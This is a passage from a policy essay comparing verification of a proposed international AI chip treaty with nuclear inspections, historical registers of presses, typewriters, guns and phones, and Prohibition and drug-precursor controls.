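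Inspectors normally return every month, every three months or every year, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. They make quick measurements of many containers to catch large thefts, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch small ones. Cameras record the material between visits. If the accounts don't balance, the agency asks for an explanation. It can report a country to the Security Council for failing to account for the material, without proving that anyone made a bomb. But the treaty specifies no penalties, so other governments must decide what to do.

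The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is small for its task. It spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities. That averages about ten days per facility.

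### Eighty kilograms of plutonium

Inspectors can count fuel rods, but a plant that separates plutonium dissolves the fuel in acid. Some of the plutonium sticks to the pipes and some leaves with the waste, so nobody can measure it exactly. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 1% is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The amount someone could steal undetected is larger still. Suppose the 1% is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely errors spread. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors must ignore any shortfall below 1.64 standard deviations. For the measured shortfall to exceed that threshold 95% of the time, the theft must be another 1.64 standard deviations larger. The smallest theft they can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3 times the uncertainty.

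| Time between stocktakes | Plutonium handled | Uncertainty at 1% | Smallest loss reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg (33 significant quantities) |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg (nearly 3) |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg (less than 1) |

More frequent stocktakes help, but a full one requires stopping the plant and flushing it out. A thief could also take half a kilogram a week, or 26 kg a year, without any weekly check reliably revealing it. Even adding up a year of weekly results would reliably detect only losses above about 37 kg, assuming each week's error is independent. An instrument that always reads slightly low would make detection less reliable.

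Real plants have had such gaps. In 2003 Japan reported that its plant at Tokai had recorded about 206 kg less plutonium than expected over a quarter of a century, roughly 3% of the total. Officials later explained most of the difference, and nobody has shown that any was stolen. Inspectors at these plants therefore also use cameras and seals, and check that the pipes match the approved design.

AI chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because an inspector can count them and read their serial numbers. In this respect they resemble missiles. Under some American and Soviet treaties, inspectors checked missiles at declared bases and watched the gates of a few factories that assembled them.

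The same measurement problem arises when the authority checks how chips were used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records its work and shows that it has too few chip-hours left over for a forbidden training run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an unexplained 1% of chip-hours would equal the full-time work of 1,000 chips, enough to exceed the draft AI treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP about once a month. Inspectors could check the declared work by rerunning some of it, but they would need a computer that both sides trusted with their secrets.

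### Iraq's hidden factories

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its declared nuclear material passed regular inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council let inspectors search the whole country. They found a large secret enrichment programme, part of it in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years. One of Iraq's enrichment methods used huge electromagnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War, then abandoned it as inefficient, and few foreign analysts had thought to look for it.

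The agency missed the programme because its standard agreements covered known material at known sites. Baker finds that these agreements repeatedly failed to reveal undeclared facilities and gave inspectors little power to investigate suspicions.

Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement. Countries that accept it must also report uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, which can reveal past enrichment because dust on a wall can contain particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone. A government that says it can't let inspectors in may offer another way to settle the question.

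More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have accepted the protocol. Baker found no known major failure of detection under the protocol. But there were only a few known attempts to cheat, and an undiscovered programme wouldn't appear in the record.

The search for secret nuclear plants still usually begins with a tip from a national intelligence agency. The IAEA has spotted some suspicious sites itself, but it has no reliable way to search a whole country. Its main contribution is to check these tips in a way that other governments can believe.

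### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency only in 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

North Korea suspended its decision to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled international inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

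Inspectors found evidence of cheating 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, but other countries had no workable punishment that North Korea feared more than it wanted the bomb. Sanctions made the country poorer, but China didn't want its neighbour to collapse, and an attack could have started a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul.

### Khan's customers and South Africa's bombs

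Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Centrifuges are spinning machines that enrich uranium, and Pakistan used the designs for its own bomb. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through traders in Dubai and workshops in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia whose managers apparently didn't know what its parts were for. The suppliers used front companies and misleading paperwork, as smugglers of AI chips do.

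Western intelligence agencies penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Years of inspections had not revealed Libya's nuclear weapons programme. Two months after the seizure, Libya agreed to give up its equipment and a bomb design. It had already opened secret talks with Britain and the United States, and was under pressure from years of sanctions and the recent invasion of Iraq.

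South Africa built six nuclear bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It dismantled them before joining in 1991 and disclosed them in 1993. Inspectors then compared decades of production records with the material that remained. They could do this because the government wanted to prove it had disarmed. The country no longer faced Soviet and Cuban forces in the region, and its leaders wanted to end its isolation.

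### Iran after the strikes

Iran hid an enrichment plant at Natanz until an exile group exposed it in 2002. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted much closer inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the agreed limits. In 2021 it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, compared with the roughly 90% that bomb designers want. That uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA could make this estimate because its inspectors were visiting the country's sites almost every day.

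Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in violation of its obligations, according to TRT World's *IAEA*. The United States then bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran had just declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked. They have never seen the plant and still don't know exactly where it is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

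Inspectors made about a dozen visits to Iran later in 2025, but none to the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and its heaviest fighting ended in April without a nuclear agreement. In September Iran let inspectors visit the Bushehr power station but nowhere else. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

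In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it still couldn't verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg. It had also lost track of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Five days later, Grossi repeated that he couldn't confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful. Iran's deputy foreign minister had just said that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war ended permanently and the United States met Iran's conditions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

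The agency can no longer verify how much of Iran's uranium stock remains or where it is. The missing records are not evidence that Iran has moved the uranium to a weapons programme, and Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of attempts to rebuild the damaged plants.

The bombing also gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out. Iranian officials say Israel and the United States used the agency's findings to justify their attacks. The American government has since offered $20 million for information about the programme, and Iran argues that this could turn inspectors into spies. The draft AI treaty would similarly combine inspection, intelligence and possible military strikes, so a government that feared an attack might refuse to say where its data centres were.

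### Why only nine?

In 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, the first four plus China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built bombs but later gave them up. Of the countries that built a bomb after 1970, only North Korea had first accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

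Inspection does not explain the whole difference. Kennedy was warning about how many countries might build a bomb, and some of them turned out not to want one. Sweden stopped its research in the 1960s, partly because its generals preferred to spend the money on conventional weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection.

The United States also used threats to stop its allies from developing nuclear weapons. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea to abandon a weapons programme, and South Korea depended too heavily on American troops to refuse. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear official who had been passing information to the CIA fled to America. The United States then made Taiwan shut down a research reactor that could have supplied plutonium, even though the IAEA had been inspecting it.

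Force and sanctions have a mixed record. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq put more effort into secret enrichment. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that inspectors hadn't known about, and Syria doesn't appear to have built another. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement but failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

Inspection has made it difficult for a country to take material from a declared plant without alerting others. It has been less reliable at revealing secret plants, and it has never by itself stopped a government that was willing to be caught. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 was right that leaving plants in national hands would make inspectors dependent on politics, but it underestimated how many countries would accept national plants under international inspection.

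### Are chips like plutonium?

Nuclear inspectors and a chip authority could both use a chokepoint, because a bomb programme requires enrichment or plutonium separation and a chip industry depends on a few lithography machines and factories. By Belfield's count of manufacturers, the chip supply is more concentrated.

Demand for AI chips is very different from demand for nuclear material. Countries can run power stations without separating plutonium, and most buy their fuel from a few suppliers. But companies all over the world want AI chips, and each restriction on them has an immediate economic cost. Developers can also switch a chip from permitted work to forbidden training in minutes, while someone with reactor fuel still has to separate the plutonium and build a weapon.

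Nuclear inspectors also have more physical evidence to work with. Plutonium and uranium give off radiation and can leave traces at a site for years. Chips give off only heat, like any other electronic equipment, and a dust sample won't show that they were in a building after they have been removed. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres.

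Physics also fixes roughly how much material a bomb needs, so 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970. A threshold for chips would go out of date, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra bombs bring little advantage once a country can retaliate after any attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so the temptation to cheat may not fade.

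Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so material that a country hid decades ago is still dangerous. A chip authority would have an advantage here, because hidden AI chips matter less each year as newer ones overtake them. The exception is a fixed limit on training, which old chips could still be used to exceed.

Baker thinks governments could inspect AI chips about as well as they have inspected nuclear material, provided they prepare. He expects the direct costs of inspection to be similar or lower. Nearly every country has agreed to reveal where its nuclear power stations are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their missiles. But his comparison depends on engineers developing secure ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and on governments coming to fear AI enough to accept the drawbacks of inspection.

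He recommends starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen later, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. But six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the Additional Protocol, which many countries still haven't accepted. An AI chip would be out of date before a reform that slow took effect.

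## Registers of presses, typewriters, guns and phones

Nuclear inspectors keep accounts at about 1,400 facilities, but a register of computing hardware could extend to devices in ordinary workshops, offices and homes. Governments have tried to list devices in such places before. England registered printing presses, Romania typewriters, Canada rifles and shotguns, and Pakistan mobile phones.

### Twenty master printers

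The Stationers' Company, London's guild of printers and booksellers, helped the English Crown control printing from the sixteenth century. The Crown wanted to suppress hostile books, and the company wanted to protect its members' monopolies.

In July 1637 the Star Chamber, a royal court, issued the strictest version of the rules. The decree, printed in full in Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, named 20 master printers, not counting those who worked for the king and the universities. Each could keep two presses, or three if he had led the company, which allowed the 20 printers little more than 40 presses in total. Each also had to give a £300 bond not to print unlicensed books.

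The court also tried to control the supply of equipment. Only four named founders could cast type. Before making a press or its ironwork, carpenters and smiths had to tell the company who had ordered it. Landlords had to report any room they let for printing. Searchers could enter houses and shops at any time and demand to see the licence for whatever was on the press. Anyone who worked an unlisted press faced the pillory and a whipping through the streets of London.

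According to *The London Printers Lamentation*, a complaint that printers published soon after the monarchy returned in 1660, a 1586 decree had already set a limit of 20, and printers were openly breaking it by 1637. The complainants wanted fewer competitors, but the Star Chamber also admitted that the older rules had proved defective.

Illegal books also came from abroad. *Illicit Printing in Early Modern England, 1588-1637* (Clayton, 2022) describes a durable network that produced them on both sides of the English Channel. The 1637 decree therefore required importers to land all books in London, where a churchman and company officers would watch the packs being opened.

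The system collapsed within four years. *Secret Printing and the Crisis of 1640* describes a hidden London press that distributed propaganda for the king's Scottish opponents in 1640 and 1641. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in July 1641 (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637*). By October the company was complaining that the operators of a secret press in Holborn were defying its searchers (Mendle 1995, *De facto freedom, de facto authority*). Parliament brought back licensing in 1643, but Mendle considers it only partly successful. By the Restoration, London had more than 60 printing houses, three times the old limit.

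The Licensing Act of 1662 revived most of the 1637 rules. The number of master printers fell to 35 by 1668, but Child, in *Decline of the Stationers' Company, 1660–1780*, attributes part of the fall to the plague and the Great Fire of London. Roger L'Estrange, the official in charge of the press, thought there were too many printers for the legal work available, and that some were therefore "forced to play the knaves in corners, or want bread".

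The act lapsed from 1679 to 1685 and expired for good in 1695. That April the House of Commons gave the Lords eighteen reasons for not renewing it, the first being that it had "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made". A smith had to report any ironwork for a press, but he might not know what his customer wanted it for. Customs officers couldn't open a packet of books without a company representative present, but they couldn't know it held books until they opened it. Officials with a warrant could search any house by day or night. The company had monopolised the classical authors and was selling poor editions at high prices.

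Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) notes that few of these reasons had to do with free speech. Members of Parliament objected mainly to the restraints on trade. The company that kept the register had used it to enrich its own members, so the system lost political support that it might have kept if it had stopped seditious books.

Chip factories face the smith's difficulty too, as TSMC found when parts it had made for Sophgo turned up in Huawei's processors.

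### Romania's typewriters

The communist government of Romania tried to trace what each machine produced. From 28 April 1983, everyone who owned a typewriter had to register it with the police. The stated aim was to stop people typing anti-communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. Shops didn't sell typewriters, and owners had to re-register them every year and explain why they needed them, according to the Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014). A book excerpt published by Far Outliers (2022) adds that owners took their machines to the police station each year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys.

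The keys mattered because letters wear down, chip or sit slightly crooked, so no two typewriters print exactly alike. Accounts of the decree commonly say that the police also kept a typed sample from each machine. They could compare a leaflet with the samples to find the typewriter that had produced it, unless the owner had altered the keys.

The police could match typed text only to typewriters on the register, because they had no sample from a machine that someone had hidden or brought in from abroad. A match also identified the machine but not the typist, which mattered in an office where many people used the same one.

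Underground writing was weaker in Romania than in other communist countries. Radio Romania International's *The underground press in communist Romania* attributes this to the political police, which it calls the most repressive in the region. The register was one of their tools, and there is no good way to separate its effect from that of informers and arrests. Several journalists and a printer from the newspaper *România liberă* still tried to publish an underground paper, and the police arrested them in January 1989, eleven months before the regime fell.

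### Canada's long guns

Canada had registered handguns for decades when Parliament voted in 1995 to require registration of rifles and shotguns too. Owners had until 2003 to register them. A rifle works without any outside service, so the police had no automatic way to notice an unregistered one. When they did find one, it was usually while investigating something else.

By the middle of that decade the register listed about seven million guns of all kinds. The government had estimated from surveys that Canadians owned just under eight million, which would mean about 90% were registered. Some critics thought the true number was twice the government's estimate, which would mean less than half were registered. Nobody could tell from the register which estimate was right, because nobody had counted the guns that Canadians had bought and inherited over the previous century.

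The cost became a scandal. In 1995 the government told Parliament that the whole firearms programme would cost 2 million Canadian dollars after fees. By March 2005 the net cost had reached $946 million, according to Public Safety Canada's *The long-gun registry* (2006). That total includes the cost of licensing gun owners as well as registering guns. The government that published the report wanted to abolish the register, but the main figures came from the Auditor General, who audits government spending independently.

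The Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) reports that a replacement computer system would cost at least $90 million. Delays accounted for about a third of this, and some costs rose because developers started work before the legislation and regulations were in place. The Auditor General also told a parliamentary committee that the accuracy of the register's information remained a problem, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

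At another hearing, also on openparliament.ca, the opposition politician Joe Comartin estimated that closing the long-gun register would save $2 million to $3 million at best. If he was right, most of the expense was in building the system and in the parts of the programme that would continue.

Researchers disagreed about the benefits of Canada's gun laws. Caillin Langmann, a Canadian physician, found in 2012 that they had no clear effect on homicide. Quebec's public health institute had linked the 1995 law to about 50 fewer homicides and 250 fewer suicides a year. That law tightened owner licensing as well as introducing registration, so neither result isolates the effect of the register.

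Canada's Conservative government, elected in 2006, lacked the votes to abolish the long-gun register until it won a majority in 2011. Parliament repealed the requirement to register long guns in April 2012, but handguns still had to be registered.

### Pakistan's phones

A mobile phone sends an identity number, called an IMEI, to the network when it connects. In May 2018 Pakistan's telecoms regulator launched a register of these numbers. Networks must block stolen phones and those with duplicate or non-standard numbers, according to the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *DIRBS SOP* (2019). Owners must also have paid import tax.

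The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority gave existing phones an amnesty, registering every phone that was operating on a Pakistani network on 15 January 2019, according to ProPakistani. If a phone had a non-standard IMEI, the regulator paired it with the telephone number in use, according to its *Clarification*. An authority could similarly accept existing AI chips without asking how their owners had obtained them.

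The tax authority collected more than 11 billion rupees (about $70 million at the time) from phone imports in roughly the first year. Legal commercial imports rose from 12 million phones in 2018 to 24.5 million in 2020, according to figures that Khalid (2023) presented for the regulator. Local assembly then replaced most of the imports. Tax and industrial policy also affected these figures, but the register gave buyers a strong reason to prefer a legal phone.

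The number of blocked phones is very large.

| Source of the count | Stolen phones | Counterfeit or replica phones |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Times' *PTA blocks over 175,000 illegal IMEI devices* (2021) | More than 175,000 | 26 million |
| CW Pakistan's *PTA Blocks Over 55 Million Fake Phones* (2025) | 826,000 | More than 55 million |
| Pakistan Today's *PTA blocks 100 million mobile devices in fiscal year 2024-25* (2026) | 868,000 | 72 million |

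Pakistan Today presents its figures as the total for one year, but the earlier counts suggest they are running totals since the register began. The count of replicas rose so fast between the last two reports that the regulator may have changed what it includes.

People evade the register mainly by copying IMEIs. A phone's software reports its IMEI, and a dealer can overwrite that number with one from a legal phone. By 2021 the regulator had found about 881,000 copied IMEIs in use with 5.28 million telephone numbers, or about six for each IMEI. According to the latest report, it has blocked 27 million phones with duplicate or copied IMEIs. A network can detect the same IMEI in several places at once, but blocking it outright may also cut off the honest owner.

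The regulator is still warning about unregistered and copied phones, according to Digital Rights Monitor. AI chips that support attestation would be harder to copy in this way.

### Devices that need a network

Pakistan's register has an advantage over the other three because an unlisted phone loses the service people buy it for. The network checks the phone automatically, so the police don't have to find it first. A press, a typewriter or a rifle works equally well whether or not its owner has registered it. Investigators in China could likewise trace even tiny Bitcoin mines because miners had to stay in contact with a pool.

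A network can refuse only its own service, however. A blocked phone can still run programs, take photographs and connect to Wi-Fi.

Chips in commercial data centres resemble phones in some ways. Their owners need customers who connect over the internet and rely on manufacturers for repairs and software updates. A government could require manufacturers to repair and update only registered chips, which would make unregistered ones less valuable. But a company that trains a model for itself needs no outside customers, and its chips will keep working without the latest update.

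A chip kept offline is more like a typewriter. It needs only electricity and cooling. An electricity company could refuse to supply a suspicious site, but it can't tell a registered chip from an unregistered one. Petrie's licensing lock would make even an offline chip depend on a service that could refuse it. The authority would then have something close to Pakistan's power over phones, but only over chips made with the lock.

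Home computers fall between the two. Most owners want internet access, so a government could order internet providers to refuse unlisted machines. But a provider normally sees only the household's router and can't reliably identify each computer behind it. To enforce the order, it would have to make every customer install software that reported the machine's identity. Owners could still use unlisted computers offline.

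### The cost of registering everything

Canada's experience gives a rough idea of what registering chips would cost. If the programme's C$946 million covered seven million guns, it came to C$135 a gun, or about US$110 at the exchange rate of the time. At that rate, a register of 20 million AI chips would cost US$2.2 billion. An H100 cost about US$31,000 in 2025, so registration would add less than half a per cent to its price.

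Registering five billion phones and computers at the same rate would cost $550 billion and add more than a third to the price of a $300 phone. This estimate is probably far too high, because the Canadian total includes licensing and troubled software, and networks can check phones automatically. But even at $5 a device, the register would cost $25 billion, and officials would have to update it whenever someone sold, replaced or threw away a device. If one record in a hundred were wrong, the register would contain 50 million errors, probably more than the number of AI chips in the world.

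This work would add little security for now, since home computers are poor substitutes for AI chips in training large models. An authority that concentrated on AI chips would avoid most of the work and lose little control.

### The case for a register that leaks

A register can be useful even if many devices are missing from it. People who want one unregistered device may get it easily, but someone who wants thousands has to take the risk repeatedly. If each illegal purchase has an independent chance *r* of exposing the buyer, the chance of completing *k* purchases undetected is

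(1 − *r*)^*k*.

Suppose a buyer can get 100 chips at a time and each purchase carries a 2% risk of detection. The buyer has an 82% chance of secretly collecting 1,000 chips, but only a 13% chance of collecting 10,000. The buyer can improve these odds by making larger purchases, as the front company in the Super Micro case did, so the authority would have to examine large orders most closely.

Registration also helps investigators trace an object to its owner. After a gunman killed four police officers near Mayerthorpe, Alberta, in 2005, the police used the gun register to trace a rifle found at the scene to the grandfather of a man who had helped the gunman. That man and another accomplice later pleaded guilty to manslaughter. A chip register could similarly lead investigators from a smuggled server to the last company registered as its owner.

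Registration also makes cases easier to prove. Under the 1637 decree, a printer with an unlisted press was guilty whatever he had printed. If possession of an unregistered AI chip were an offence, inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the chip had been doing.

Canadian gun owners objected that criminals would never register their guns, so the law would burden only honest people. That argument is weaker for AI chips, because the authority can use the makers' sales records to list the first buyers itself and estimate how many chips are missing. Canada could not do this with guns.

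### Surveillance

Officials can use a register for more than its original purpose. Hussain (2018) reports that Pakistan's regulator expected its phone register to help collect tax and help the police trace illegal devices. Pakistani telephone numbers are linked to national identity cards, so a record of which phone uses which number could also help the police track a journalist or a political opponent.

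Canadian gun owners feared that registration would lead to confiscation. In 2020, eight years after the repeal, the government banned about 1,500 models of firearm. It had no central list of who owned many of the newly banned rifles, because it had destroyed the old records. Supporters of registration can argue that losing the records made the public less safe, while opponents can argue that the ban proves their fears were reasonable.

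A register of AI chips in large data centres would mainly expose companies' business plans. A government could use a register of home computers to find out who owns the machines people now use to write and publish, as Romania wanted to do with typewriters. Doctorow's warning that control of computers leads to surveillance of their owners is strongest for home computers.

A government can limit the danger by recording less, or by deleting records it no longer needs. Canada erased most of its long-gun records in 2012. Quebec went to court to keep its share, lost in 2015 and had to build a new register. Many governments and companies would want assurance that records deleted from an international chip register were gone, but none could be certain that every copy had been erased.

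## Bans on alcohol and drugs

The registers in Canada and Pakistan listed things that people could legally own, but the United States went further with alcohol. During Prohibition, from January 1920 to December 1933, the constitution banned making, selling, transporting or importing alcoholic drinks, though drinking them remained legal. Doctors could still prescribe whisky, churches could serve wine and factories could use industrial alcohol, so officials had to guard these legal supplies as well as search for smugglers and secret distilleries.

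### How much did people drink?

Illegal sellers published no sales figures during Prohibition, so economists have to infer how much people drank. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, deaths from alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They measured how each had varied with alcohol consumption in years with reliable sales figures, then used that relationship to estimate consumption under Prohibition.

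"Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition" (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) found that drinking in the United States fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level when the ban began, then rose to between 60% and 70% over the next several years. Drinking stayed at almost the same level just after repeal, which suggests that the ban was preventing little drinking by then. But repeal came during the Depression, when people had less to spend, so a legal market in better times might have sold much more.

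Cirrhosis deaths, arrests for drunkenness and deaths from alcohol poisoning are all imperfect measures of how much people drink. Cirrhosis takes years to develop, but a damaged liver can partly recover once someone stops drinking, so the death rate responds faster to a fall in drinking than to a rise. Arrests can rise or fall because police change how readily they arrest drunks. Bootleg liquor was sometimes poisonous, so poisoning deaths could rise even if people drank no more than before.

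Later studies found a smaller effect. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) suggested that Prohibition may not have raised prices much, because black-market sellers could evade regulations and taxes cheaply. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compared states, many of which had banned alcohol before 1920. It found that the state bans had little effect on cirrhosis and that part of the national decline came before Prohibition began. It estimated that the national ban reduced cirrhosis by 10% to 20%.

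The ban also changed what people drank. In *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020) compared cities that legalised alcohol at different times after 1933 and linked repeal to an 11.6% fall in the rate of deaths from accidents not involving cars, a category that includes poisoning by adulterated alcohol.

But repeal did harm too. *Legalise It*, an article by the same researchers republished by Naked Capitalism, attributes 4,493 additional infant deaths a year to repeal, possibly because heavy drinkers drank more during pregnancy. Infant deaths rose as much in counties that stayed dry as in neighbouring counties that allowed sales, probably because people crossed the county line to buy alcohol.

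### One agent for 70,000 people

The federal government began Prohibition with about 1,500 enforcement agents for a population of 106 million. It expected the states to do much of the work, but many spent almost nothing on it. Maryland never passed an enforcement law, and New York repealed its own in 1923.

Prohibition agents were poorly paid, and bootleggers could offer them far more than their salaries. In roughly the first decade of Prohibition, the government dismissed about one in twelve agents for offences such as bribery and extortion. Local police were no more reliable. Roy Olmstead, a police lieutenant in Seattle, became one of the region's largest smugglers of Canadian whisky.

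George Remus, a lawyer who moved to Cincinnati, exploited the exemption for medicinal alcohol. He bought distilleries with stocks of whisky and drug companies with permits to sell it, then had his own men hijack the trucks carrying the properly documented whisky. A company could try the same with AI chips by registering them properly and then reporting them stolen or destroyed. This is why the draft AI treaty would count a broken chip as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

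In 1929 Congress responded to widespread evasion of Prohibition by raising the maximum prison sentence for a first offence from six months to five years, but the ban ended four years later. Its supporters had expected it to last because repeal required a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, one of its sponsors, said repeal had as much chance as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. But the Depression made the lost taxes and jobs harder to accept, and many voters were tired of gangsters and corrupt officials.

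### How enforcement can enrich sellers

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) explains that tougher enforcement can increase the amount of money in an illegal trade, depending on how strongly buyers respond to price.

The smuggler's sum took the selling price as given and asked how many losses a smuggler could bear. Becker and his colleagues let the price change. Suppose each load costs *c* to produce and deliver, the seller spends *a* on avoiding capture, the authorities seize a share *p* of loads, and each capture brings a further penalty *F*. The seller breaks even when

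(1 − *p*) × price = *c* + *a* + *pF*.

More seizures, heavier penalties and more spending on evasion all raise the price sellers need to break even. If the market price is lower than that, some sellers quit, and the shortage pushes the price up until the rest break even. In the table's invented example, tougher enforcement doubles the price and buyers purchase 25% less.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
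| Share of loads seized | 10% | 30% |
| Cost of producing and delivering a load | 80 | 80 |
| Spending on evasion per load | 10 | 30 |
| Further penalty for each capture | 0 | 100 |
| Break-even price | 100 | 200 |
| Loads that reach buyers | 100 | 75 |
| Loads sent | 111 | 107 |
| Buyers' total spending | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Sellers' total spending on evasion | 1,100 | 3,200 |

Buyers receive a quarter less but spend 50% more. Sellers lose more loads on the way, so they still send almost as many as before. They also spend nearly three times as much on evasion, including bribes. If buyers had instead cut their purchases by 75%, their spending would have halved.

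Becker and colleagues conclude that the less buyers or sellers respond to price, the more it costs society to reduce supply further. An earlier version of their paper, *The Economic Theory of Illegal Goods* (2004), argues that a tax on a legal good could reduce output more than the best level of enforcement against an illegal one, even if some producers operated secretly to avoid the tax. It also argues that when buyers respond little to price, a ban is worth enforcing only if the product causes society net harm.

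This is a stronger objection to a general ban on AI chips than to a ban on dangerous training runs. Most AI chips do useful work, and a tax would slow their spread without creating as large a black market as a ban would. But a government determined to build a forbidden system would pay the tax.

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that 140,000 H100s were smuggled in 2024. At $50,000 each, the price one Chinese buyer paid, those chips would have cost $7 billion. If enforcement doubled the price and buyers bought a quarter fewer, they would spend $10.5 billion on 105,000 chips.

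Nobody has measured how strongly these buyers respond to price. They can currently use Huawei's chips, rent computing power abroad or buy weaker American chips when the US government allows it, which should make them less willing to pay smugglers' prices. A stricter authority would try to close off all three options. If it succeeded, there would be fewer chips to steal, but each would be worth more to a smuggler.

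### Two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients

Makers of methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant, needed ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, chemicals common in cold and asthma medicines. In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration tried to disrupt the trade by shutting down two companies that it believed supplied more than half of these ingredients nationwide.

*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50% and admissions for treatment by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people arrested fell by 55%. The paper found no evidence of a substantial fall in property crime or violence.

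The price of methamphetamine returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and methamphetamine arrests nearly returned to their old levels within 18 months. Even so, Dobkin and Nicosia thought the effort might be the Drug Enforcement Administration's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major drug. They attributed the success to the concentrated supply of ingredients and warned that the method may not work as well for cocaine and heroin, in a passage Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*.

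Later controls had a similar history. Amphetamine use declined in the mid-2000s as governments restricted the ingredients. But *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and Costs* reports that American deaths from stimulants of this kind rose by more than 250% between 2008 and 2015, as cheap, pure methamphetamine became more available. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect on methamphetamine prices from a law requiring a prescription for medicines containing the ingredients. They concluded that such laws could reduce the number of small domestic laboratories, but that production might just move elsewhere.

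By then, large Mexican laboratories supplied much of the American methamphetamine market. When Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine too, the laboratories switched to a process that starts from different chemicals.

### Treaties and record harvests

The drug treaties apply similar controls worldwide. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 limits drugs such as morphine and cocaine to medical and scientific uses. Governments estimate how much they will need each year, and the International Narcotics Control Board compares these estimates with reports of production and trade. Exporters and importers need permission for each shipment.

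A second convention, from 1988, requires governments to monitor trade in the chemicals used to make drugs and to warn one another about suspicious orders. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a study of the Czech Republic, cites the board's view that controlling the boundary between legal and illegal trade in these chemicals is one of the most valuable ways to reduce the supply of drugs.

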